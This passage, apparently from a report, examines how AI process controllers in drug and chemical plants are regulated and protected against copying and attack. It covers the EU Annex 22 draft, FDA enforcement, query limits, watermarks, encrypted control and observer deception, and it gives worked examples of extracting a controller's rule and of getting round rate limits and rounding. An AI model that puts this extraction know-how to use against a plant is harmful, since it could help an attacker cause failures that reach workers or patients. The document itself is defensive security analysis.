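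Regulators may drop the ban on changing and probabilistic models. In its comments, ISPE asked them to allow these models in critical uses if companies evaluate the models rigorously and keep them under control. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact on quality and patients instead of its type. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July where experts were asked how a company could validate an adaptive model, and whether some decisions are too critical to leave to a model under any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

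Dropping the ban might change less than the industry hopes. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that companies using language models would still struggle to meet the draft's other requirements. For example, a company has to prove that its test data played no part in training the model, which it can't do without knowing what text the model learned from.

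### Testing and human review

Under the draft, an expert in the process first describes what the model is for and which inputs it will receive, including rare variations and inputs that could cause errors. The company sets the pass marks before the test, and they must be at least as high as the performance of whatever the model replaces. The test data must cover the whole range of expected inputs, and the people who train the model should normally have had no access to the data. Where possible, the system should record a confidence score for each prediction or classification. If the score is very low, the company should consider having the model output "undecided".

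A confidence threshold helps with cases that the model finds difficult. It does nothing about a model that is confidently wrong, as KataGo was.

The draft calls for test data that represent both common and rare cases of normal use, but it does not require a search for the worst input. Like the simulated condenser's controller, a model could pass a careful test of this kind and still have failure points that an outsider's guided search would find. The draft also discourages generated test data, which a company must fully justify. That is sensible if the concern is unrealistic data, but inputs from a guided search are generated too. A company could avoid this problem by running the search during development, before the formal test.

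Human review can partly replace testing. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft says the company should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. For critical processes, this may mean checking every output.

Checking outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online. A client used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, which are departures from the approved procedure. The quality team approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site had never received a "high" rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't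 find words from its training, such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium.

Nobody attacked that tool, but an outsider with a copy could have found the same fault in an afternoon by describing one event in several ways. The reviewers did not find it by reading individual ratings. The draft asks companies to monitor a model's performance and to check whether its inputs still resemble those it was designed for. The second check might have caught this error early.

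### The American position

The FDA has no equivalent of the European condition that models be fixed. Its 2025 draft guidance, described in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. RAPS's *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI* summarises the approach as a risk-based assessment of whether a model is credible for one specific use. The same article quotes an FDA official who regards AI as software like any other and says people ultimately make the decisions.

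FDA plans to issue more specific guidance. Its 2026 guidance agenda for drug quality includes AI and machine learning, and RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions and more* reports a later addition on assuring the quality of AI-based software in drug manufacturing.

Meanwhile, the agency has enforced its existing rules. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, apparently its first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing. According to BioSpace, the company had used AI to write procedures, product specifications and master production records without adequately reviewing them. It had also failed to validate its process, and staff said the AI agent had never told them this was required. Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

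The letter says that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) asks how much review this requires in practice. No quality unit could follow the rule literally for a controller that adjusts a feeder every second, because it would have to clear 86,400 outputs a day, each before it took effect. The letter was about documents, so the FDA probably did not have controllers in mind, but a manufacturer can't be certain until the FDA publishes the planned guidance.

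The European draft therefore restricts the type of model, while the FDA focuses on who is responsible for the model's output. The FDA might accept an adaptive controller if the company could justify it, but the current European text would exclude it from critical work.

### A fixed model as a target

Freezing a model lets a company test a version and then use exactly that version. As at Yokkaichi, it also means that a stolen copy stays identical to the model in use. This argument is an inference from the draft's text, which does not discuss theft or imitation of a model.

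Repeatable output also makes model extraction cheaper. Suppose a model estimates the moisture of flour, and its answers to the same question scatter by about 2 points around their average. An outsider who wants the average can repeat the question, and for independent answers

remaining scatter = 2 ÷ √(number of repeats)

Reducing the scatter to 0.2 takes 100 repeats, whereas one query to a deterministic model gives the exact answer. Randomness therefore means that copying the model takes more queries, but it doesn't prevent copying, and it offers no protection if somebody steals the files.

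A failure in a fixed model also remains until the company changes the model. The draft requires the company to document every change and decide whether to retest the model, with a full justification if it decides not to. This discourages careless repairs but also delays good ones. If approval takes three months, the faulty model stays in use for three months after the company discovers the failure, unless the company takes it out of service. If only an outsider knows about the failure, it remains until some other change happens to remove it.

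The paperwork is a further source of information. A company that follows the draft will hold a file that describes its model unusually well:

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Description of the intended use | Limitations and misleading inputs the company already knows about |
| Test data with correct answers | The range of conditions the company tested |
| Confidence scores | Which cases the model found difficult |
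| Features behind each decision | What the model pays attention to |

Combined with the model's answers, the test data would also be good material for training an imitation. The draft calls for access controls on these data, a log of who has opened or changed them, and no copies outside one repository. These measures are meant to keep the test valid, but they also make theft harder.

The draft asks companies to detect unauthorised changes to the model. This would not reveal copying, because copying a file does not change it. Annex 11, the existing GMP text on computer systems, covers security more generally. EMA asked the workshop's experts whether Annex 11 deals well enough with tampering and unauthorised access to AI systems, or whether Annex 22 needs its own wording.

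### Testing a model that keeps changing

Letting the model keep learning might not be safer. Any copy would soon go out of date, but so would the owner's tests.

Suppose a bakery uses a model to spot burnt loaves and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. The rule used earlier for the Yokkaichi record puts the upper limit on the miss rate at three divided by the number of trials, so the model has to catch about 300 burnt loaves without a miss. The bakery runs this test once if the model is frozen, but if the model retrains every night, the bakery needs 300 new burnt loaves a day, or about 110,000 a year, to have the same confidence in each version. It could reuse the same loaves, but the model may gradually adapt to them, which is why the European draft calls for a record of how often a company has used its test data.

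A changing model also makes tampering harder to notice. With a frozen model, the owner can compute a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and compare it with the approved one. Any difference means the file has changed. If a model learns every night, its checksum changes every night too, so a difference no longer points to tampering. And if the model learns from production data, someone who can influence those data may be able to train a new failure into it, which is impossible with a frozen model.

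Changing a model also doesn't reliably remove its old failures. The Go program KataGo kept its weakness to rings of stones through several rounds of retraining meant to fix it, and ordinary retraining on a factory's data wouldn't target such a weakness. A change makes an outsider's knowledge of the model's failures less precise, but it also leaves the owner without evidence that the model works, even though the owner has to rely on it every day.

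The case for fixed models seems stronger, at least where a wrong output could reach a patient. A company could get some of the benefit of change without continuous learning by replacing its model on a schedule, testing each version fully and searching it for failures before release. At four versions a year, the bakery would need 1,200 burnt loaves, and a stolen copy would match the model in use for three months at most. The draft's rules on change would permit scheduled replacement, but the validation work gives companies a reason to leave a working model alone.

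### What release tests catch

If a model does fail, the laboratory may still stop the batch. How likely that is depends on how the error is spread through the product. Imagine a jam factory that tests 20 jars, picked at random, from a very large batch, with a test that never misses a bad jar:

| Share of jars that are bad | Chance that the test finds at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
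| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

A soft sensor that reads wrongly all day spoils the whole batch, so the laboratory should notice when it tests the first jar. An inspection network that misses one rare kind of flaw lets through only a few bad items among thousands of good ones, so a small sample will probably miss them. A laboratory test can also reveal only problems with what it measures, so a factory that tests its jam just for sugar won't learn from the test that the jam has failed to set.

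The laboratory helps most when it is independent of the model. Some drug makers have approval for real-time release testing, in which measurements made during production replace some of the usual tests on the finished product. This is faster, and it can cover far more of the batch than 20 samples would. But if one soft sensor both guides the process and supplies the figure for release, a single error can spoil the batch and also cause it to be released. The shared thermometer in the hot-water loop caused the same problem. Testing even some batches in the laboratory by a different method would limit how long such an error could last.

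If patients or pharmacists report a problem after a drug's release, the company can test the samples it kept, perhaps for something nobody had thought to measure before. The batch record shows which materials, equipment and settings were used to make the product, so the company can recall the affected batches and leave the others on sale. Both reduce the number of people harmed, but they don't protect the first patients. The record can also contain the model's wrong estimates, in which case a faulty batch will look normal. An intruder who could alter the records would make the investigation harder, though the stored samples would remain as physical evidence.

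An outsider who wanted a faulty medicine to reach patients would therefore need a medically significant failure that the release tests miss, and a way to trigger it inside the factory.

### NotPetya at Merck

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya disrupted the worldwide operations of Merck, the American drug manufacturer known as MSD outside North America. It is the best-known cyberattack on a drug manufacturer, and it did not require copying an AI controller. The malware spread from a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and scrambled the data on the Windows computers it infected. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was the main target, and Merck was one of many international companies affected.

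According to Merck's 2017 annual report, the attack disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. Unfilled orders reduced sales that year by about $260 million, and the company put manufacturing and recovery costs at another $285 million after insurance payments. It also borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, from a US government stockpile, partly because production had stopped.

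NotPetya's makers did not need to know how to make a vaccine, and the malware contained nothing aimed at a production process. Drug factories are especially exposed to this kind of attack because they can't sell a batch without its records. Losing the computers that hold those records can stop deliveries even if the production line still works and the product is good.

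## Limiting what outsiders can learn: the nine-agency guidance of December 2025

An attacker who wants to exploit an AI controller needs to understand the controller and its process, as NotPetya's makers did not, and a plant can make both harder to learn about. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published relevant advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), which covers learned models, language models and AI agents. The agencies want owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI, and NSA (2025), one of the nine, advises adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

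### Which copies the measures block

Most of the guidance is about reliability, but several of its measures also affect copying:

| Measure | Copy it makes harder to get | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting engineering configuration data | A simulator built from the plant's own documents | Published chemistry and standard designs |
| Restricting the process data that models receive | An imitation or simulator trained on those data | Anything a model has already absorbed |
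| Pushing data out of OT, with no standing way in | Files stored on the plant's network | The data, once they arrive elsewhere |
| Contract terms for vendors | Model files, simulators and logs at the vendor | Whatever the vendor needs for its work |
| Logging the AI's inputs and outputs | None, though a log may reveal a theft | The log itself |
| Red-teaming and fallback | None, but an outsider's copy becomes less useful | The model |

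CISA and ASD's ACSC stress that engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists, logic diagrams and descriptions of how the plant operates, keep their value for a long time. A trained model may also retain process readings, so a plant should protect it as carefully as the data it was trained on. When a contract with a vendor ends, the plant should ask the vendor to delete the model as well as the data.

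Pushing data out means that the plant sends data to the AI system and accepts no connections from it. Suppose a greenhouse shares its temperatures with an adviser. If the adviser logs in to the greenhouse's computer to read them, anyone who steals the adviser's password can log in too. If the computer instead sends the temperatures every hour and accepts no incoming connections, a thief who breaks into the adviser's computer can read the temperatures but can't log in to the greenhouse's computer.

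The agencies also prefer plants to send only the summaries that the AI needs. Summaries can hide the moments most useful to someone copying the controller. If the inflow to a tank is 10 litres a minute and rises to 14 for six minutes, the hourly average is 10.4, so a burst that would have revealed the controller's rule is almost lost in measurement error. Hourly averages may be enough for a model that predicts when a pump needs maintenance, but a controller can't work from them.

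One-way transfer out of OT suits AI that forecasts or advises better than AI that controls the process, because a controller running outside OT also has to send its decisions back in. For AI that controls the process, the agencies recommend limiting what it can do without a person's involvement.

Vendors often hold the best material for copying a controller, as Yokogawa probably did for the Yokkaichi tower. The agencies advise owners to settle in the contract where the vendor stores data and hosts models, whether it may train on the plant's data, and whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Customers need these notices, but notices about a widely sold product may also reach outsiders, who would then know where to start looking for failures.

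Logging creates a similar conflict. The agencies recommend recording every input and output with its time, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They also want records of who connects to the AI and how much data leaves, which might expose somebody copying the model files. But the log of inputs and outputs would also help a copier train an imitation. A plant could keep the full log on a separate system for a few weeks and only summaries after that, but it would then lose evidence about any intrusion it discovered late.

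In red-teaming, people attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agencies want testing to begin on separate test equipment and in simulation, where the owner can do what an outsider would do with a copy. They also advise owners to set in advance the thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual operation. This fallback works even if an outsider has a perfect copy, provided that the plant detects the AI's errors.

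### What the agencies leave vague

The guidance never mentions model extraction or limits on queries. The agencies ask owners to plan for attacks specific to AI, but their examples are adversarial inputs and poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). They treat a model mainly as something attackers might manipulate. For further techniques, they refer readers to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

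Many of the measures are also too vague for anyone to check whether an owner has followed them. The agencies advise owners to red-team "regularly" and to move a system into production after "sufficient" testing, but don't specify how often or how much. Some vagueness is unavoidable in advice meant for dams, power grids and chemical plants. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT. All of the guidance is voluntary. The companies named as contributors are BP and five suppliers of network or security products.

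The agencies call it vital for owners to understand the states in which their AI can fail, but they give no advice on who should see a list of those states or how to store it, an omission that matters especially for copied controllers.

### Access, query limits and coarser answers

The *Model Extraction* page of RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with copying. It rates these attacks as fairly easy where a system has no safeguards, and their consequences as high. It considers controllers harder to copy than models with simpler outputs, but considers copying them still feasible with imitation learning.

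Authentication, or checking who is asking, is the most basic defence. RAND recommends giving each application its own credentials with the fewest possible privileges, so that the owner can cancel one set without disturbing the others. It also recommends placing a software interface between users and the model's parameters, so that staff can run the model without holding a file they could copy. Nobody seems to have measured how many extraction attempts such controls prevent, although a single password stopped the Monterrey intruder at the gateway. The main drawback for a plant is that these controls could lock out an engineer who needs the system urgently.

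Query limits cap the number of questions a user can ask in a given time. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) lists the query budget among the main practical constraints on an attacker. Suppose a vendor runs a controller as a cloud service, and the plant queries it once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. The vendor sets the limit at 1,500 to leave room for repeats. An intruder who has stolen the plant's login then has 60 spare queries a day, so

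time needed for 800 queries = 800 ÷ 60 ≈ 13 days

Eight hundred queries were enough to build the substitutes for the Amazon and Google models. An intruder could send that many within minutes without the limit but would need almost two weeks with it, which gives the vendor time to notice. The limit has little downside unless the plant suddenly has to control the process faster. RAND's page on extraction includes query limits among the safeguards, but its table of controls lists them as a defense against overload, not model theft.

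Coarser answers reveal less per query. Take the tank controller whose rule an outsider worked out from three log entries, and suppose it now rounds its valve openings to the nearest 5 per cent. The entries read 35, 45 and 45 instead of 35, 45 and 43, and the outsider calculates b as 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 instead of 2. Someone who can send queries can still find the levels at which the answer changes. At an inflow of 10 litres a minute, it goes from 40 to 45 at 1.15 m and from 45 to 50 at 1.25 m, so

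a = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50

which is exactly right. Rounding therefore makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it. The cost falls on the process, because the valve now also moves in steps of 5 and can be up to 2.5 points away from where the controller would have put it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* warns of the same trade-off for defences that add noise to a model's answers, which need careful tuning if the model is to stay useful.

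Withholding information that the process doesn't use is easier. OWASP, which publishes free security advice, recommends in *Input threats* that a model's confidence scores be obscured, since many attacks rely on detailed outputs. A drug maker that has to record such scores under Europe's draft rule could keep them in its own files rather than send them out with each answer.

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, accepts query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as mitigations, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both. It also reports that researchers have recovered simple neural networks without queries, using the electromagnetic signals of the hardware that runs them. This would concern a plant whose controller sits in a device that outsiders can buy or handle. NIST adds that differential privacy, a mathematical method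 of hiding individual records in training data, gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

### Spotting unusual queries

An owner can also look for extraction while it is happening. PRADA, a detector described in *JudgeStealer* (2026), measures the distances between a user's queries. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users, but the artificial queries typical of extraction distort the curve. Another detector, SEAT, learns to recognise long series of very similar queries.

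This method should work well in a plant, because readings there change smoothly. If a tank's level normally moves by a centimetre between readings, a query about a level half a metre away stands out. An outsider who asked only about ordinary levels would be harder to spot, but would learn only how the controller behaves at those levels, where it is least likely to fail.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the detector wrongly flags one query in 10,000 and the controller receives one every second, staff will have to look into eight or nine false alarms a day. Many would probably come from equipment faults and process upsets, which also produce unusual readings.

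When a plant's controller receives a suspicious query, it would be safer to alert somebody and leave the answer unchanged than to distort it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes defences that distort a model's answers only for abnormal queries. This makes sense for a service that labels photographs, but in a plant the most abnormal readings are likely to come from a process in trouble. The controller would then give a deliberately wrong answer when accuracy matters most.

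### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that passes from a model to its copies and lets the owner recognise them. In the most common type, the owner chooses secret trigger inputs and shifts the model's answers slightly towards a telltale output as queries get closer to a trigger. A copy trained on those answers learns the same shift. The owner then sends the triggers to a suspect model and checks whether the telltale output appears more often than it would by chance.

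Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods on image-recognition models in *Neural Honeytrace*. None stopped the copying. The copies averaged between 77 and 86 per cent accuracy, depending on the method, compared with 90 or 91 per cent for the originals. Attackers who expected a watermark could also weaken it, and with one older method they cut the share of triggers that worked from 39.9 to 2.1 per cent.

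The weaker the watermark, the more questions the owner has to ask to prove copying. The number grows with the square, so a trigger that works half as often needs four times as many queries. Xu and colleagues give these figures for a model that identifies birds, under the most damaging attack:

| Method | Triggers that still worked | Queries needed for proof |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 0.24% | 6,710,128 |
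| EWE | 1.6% | 150,978 |
| MEA-Defender | 4.0% | 24,156 |
| Neural Honeytrace, their own | 25.6% | 590 |

The formula printed in the paper gives twice these numbers, but the comparison between the methods stays the same. A fifth method left no usable trace in the worst case.

An owner can check a suspect model for a watermark only if the copier offers the model to the public, as a competitor would. Someone who copies a plant's controller to search for failures has no reason to show the copy to anyone. A watermark's trigger is also, by design, an input that produces a wrong answer, so putting a watermark into a controller would add a failure point. Watermarks therefore seem better suited to a vendor's advisory software than to software that directly controls equipment such as valves.

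### Computing on encrypted data

A plant that uses a cloud service has to worry about the host as well as the service's users. Homomorphic encryption lets the host calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, a plant that wants the host to add 40 and 2 without learning either number can add a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second. The host adds 1,040 and 2,002 and returns 3,042, and the plant subtracts 3,000 to get 42. Real schemes use far stronger mathematics, and fully homomorphic ones can multiply as well as add.

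Holaza, Kalúz and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Security*, applied this to model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the process to choose the best next moves within set limits. They calculated the controller's decisions in advance and approximated them with a polynomial, a formula that needs only addition and multiplication. A cloud computer can then evaluate the formula without being able to read the plant's measurements or the controller's coefficients. They tried the method on a laboratory-scale process.

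Encryption reduces precision and adds computing time. The scheme works only with whole numbers, so the plant first multiplies each reading by a power of ten and drops any remaining decimals. With one decimal place, 21.37 becomes 213, and the controller works with 21.3. Holaza and colleagues treat the lost digits as another disturbance and design the controller to stay stable despite it. Multiplying encrypted numbers is also slow. *Variational Encrypted Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that earlier designs either had the plant decrypt intermediate results at every round or stopped after a single step of the calculation, which worsened control. It proposes a protocol that needs only one polynomial evaluation for each decision.

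This protects strongly against a thief at the cloud provider, who would find only encrypted coefficients, but offers no protection against one inside the plant, where the readings and valve positions have to be unencrypted for the equipment to act on them.

### Observers and thieves

In the cloud example, an outsider who reads the plant's traffic gets all 1,440 pairs of readings and decisions every day without sending any queries. The vendor's limit never applies, and its detector registers nothing unusual, because all the queries come from the plant.

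In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) show how much an observer can learn in an easy case. They simulated an electric motor that a controller switches on and off at random, and recorded the controller's commands and the motor's speed in ten one-minute runs. Neural networks trained on these recordings predicted the speed with a typical error of about 0.4 per cent of the running speed. The frequent switching helped because a system reveals most about its behaviour just after a change. Fernandes and colleagues note that an observer may need much longer when a process is mostly steady, as many chemical processes are.

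Fernandes and colleagues propose a defence that feeds the observer slightly false measurements. They trained 30 models of the motor, calculated which small changes to the recorded speed would increase each model's errors most, averaged the results and applied the changes during the two seconds after each switch. Models trained on the altered recordings made larger errors than models trained on recordings with the same amount of random noise, and the difference grew as the changes got bigger. The changes also worsened the results of a conventional method of learning a system's behaviour. Because false measurements could disturb a real process, the defence is intended for decoys, imitation plants set up to attract and study intruders.

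Other researchers propose deceiving observers of the real system. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the defender temporarily adds an extra input that changes how the system behaves, so the observer learns the wrong rule. In a chemical plant, this would mean moving real valves even though there may be no observer. *On the Output Redundancy of LTI Systems* (2024) describes a gentler method, which disguises the sensor readings with an added signal that the owner can remove. In a simulation, the eavesdropper's estimates became biased while the owner still recovered the true input exactly. This method protects readings as they travel through a network, but not in a historian that stores them after the signal is removed.

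An owner who can't stop observers can try to make what they learn less useful. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tests attacks built from 20 recorded runs of simulated vehicles. On one driving task, controllers hardened by adversarial training had a safety cost (a score for how badly a vehicle breaks its safety limits) of 0.1 to 15 under random disturbances, compared with 48 for the ordinary controller. But the attack raised the hardened controllers' safety cost to between 65 and 72. Hardening also lowered the performance score on a drone task from 1,137 to 553.

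Slower driving worked better. On another task, controllers trained by a different method drove more cautiously and scored 7 to 15 per cent lower in normal use, but attacks up to a certain size did no harm. Under attacks twice that size, their safety penalty was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. Running a process further from its limits has a similar benefit, as it did for the simulated bioreactor.

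Defences at the interface don't stop an attacker who has the stolen files. OWASP similarly notes that controls on access, volume and detail don't help against an attacker who can use the same model or a similar one. The remaining defences are guarding the files and replacing the model from time to time.

### How far a plant can rely on secrecy

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment. Only the key should be secret, because users can easily change it. By the same principle, a plant should stay safe even if an attacker knows its design. A bursting disc meets this standard because it breaks at the same pressure no matter who has read its data sheet, but a controller doesn't if its safety depends on nobody finding its failure points.

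The principle is even more persuasive for plants than for ciphers, because a plant's secrets are harder to replace. An owner can change a leaked password in a minute but can't rebuild a distillation tower whenever its drawings leak. Process secrets are also hard to keep. RAND argues in a report on AI security that the know-how behind AI models is much harder to contain than the model files, because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people. Process knowledge is hard to contain for the same reason, since much of it is known to operators, contractors and former employees.

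Secrecy also creates risks, because fewer people can examine a controller and find its mistakes. A plant that tells nobody about a failure leaves other users of the same product exposed to it.

The case for secrecy is that delay gives defenders time to act. Suppose a plant has a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing an intruder who is gathering information on its network. The chance of noticing at some point is

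1 − 0.9^(number of months)

which is 47 per cent for an intruder who needs six months and 72 per cent for one who needs twelve. Withholding a document that would have saved the intruder half a year therefore does real good, even though the intruder could eventually do without it. But the benefit comes only from work that exposes the intruder. Making the search on a stolen copy take twice as long costs the attacker computing time and nothing else.

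Delaying an outsider also helps more if the owner regularly replaces the controller. Suppose an outsider needs six months to build a good imitation. If the owner replaces the controller every four months, the imitation will always be out of date before it is finished. With yearly replacement, the outsider has an accurate copy half of the time. Replacement helps less if the new controller shares the old one's weaknesses.

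The two positions are mostly compatible in practice. A plant can design its protections as if an attacker knows everything and still make that knowledge hard to get. It would be a mistake to leave out an independent shutdown system because the drawings are confidential.

### The owner's list of known failures

An owner who follows the advice on testing and red-teaming will end up with a list of conditions under which the controller goes wrong. This list would be more useful to an outsider than the model, because the outsider would otherwise have to search for those conditions. It may also record which barriers would stop each failure, information that no copy of the controller contains.

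Operators need much of the same information, because they can't train for failures nobody has told them about. A plant that hid its list of failures from them, to guard against an attack that may never happen, could lose much of the tenfold gain in reliability that HSE allows for exceptional care over alarms and training. In the United States, federal process safety rules also entitle workers at plants with highly hazardous chemicals to see their employer's analyses of what could go wrong.

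A sensible compromise is to divide the list by purpose. For the hot-water loop, an operator needs a card with the instruction "If the AI asks for more heat while the flow is falling, switch to manual." Engineers also need the file of exact readings that made the model do this in testing, and the program that found them, so they can repair the model and test the repair. The operator doesn't need either, and engineers can keep both on a computer that isn't connected to the AI system or its vendor.

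An outsider who reads the card still learns something, but mostly what to expect and how the staff will respond. The exact readings would let the outsider reproduce the failure on a copy of the controller and look for others like it. Keeping the readings off the card works better for some failures than for others. Some are so simple that any useful warning reveals them completely, and the plant should fix these or block them with an interlock instead of trying to keep them secret.

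A list of old failures stays sensitive after they are repaired, because it can help outsiders find new ones. KataGo's repaired versions, for example, lost to slightly different rings of stones.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to defend a controller against the attacks described here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. Providers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and they must address feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where a model's outputs can distort its later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoning, adversarial inputs and "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define the last term, but it probably includes model extraction, in which case the Act would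 go a step further than the nine agencies' guidance.

But most AI controllers in chemical and drug plants are probably not high-risk under the Act. One route into that category is a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but not chemical or pharmaceutical production. A chemical site that also heats a nearby town might be affected. Even then, the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A controller that runs the process hardly fits that description.

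An AI system also counts as high-risk under product law if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain European rules and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. The rules listed in 2024 include those for pressure equipment and equipment used in explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants. A manufacturer that built a learned model into the safety function of a pressure vessel could come under Article 15, but a company that adds an AI controller to its existing control system, as ENEOS Materials did in Japan, probably would not.

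These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, after an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Chemical and drug makers already have broader cybersecurity duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, but it has no specific rules for AI models. Annex 22 may add such rules for drug makers.

The United States used to have a security programme specifically for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites that held more than set amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them. The government required the sites it judged to be high-risk, a little over 3,000 in the programme's last years, to carry out an approved security plan. The plan had to meet 18 standards, one of which covered cyberattacks, including attacks on process control. The programme also restricted who could see these plans, and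 the same restriction would have suited a list of known failures.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. CISA, which ran the programme, lost the power to inspect the sites, enforce their plans and check their staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists. CISA also led the work on the 2025 guidance. It could once have pressed a high-risk chemical plant to protect its control systems, but now it can only offer advice and voluntary assessments. Federal rules on preventing chemical accidents remain in force, but they deal mainly with equipment failure and human error rather than people who deliberately look for failures.
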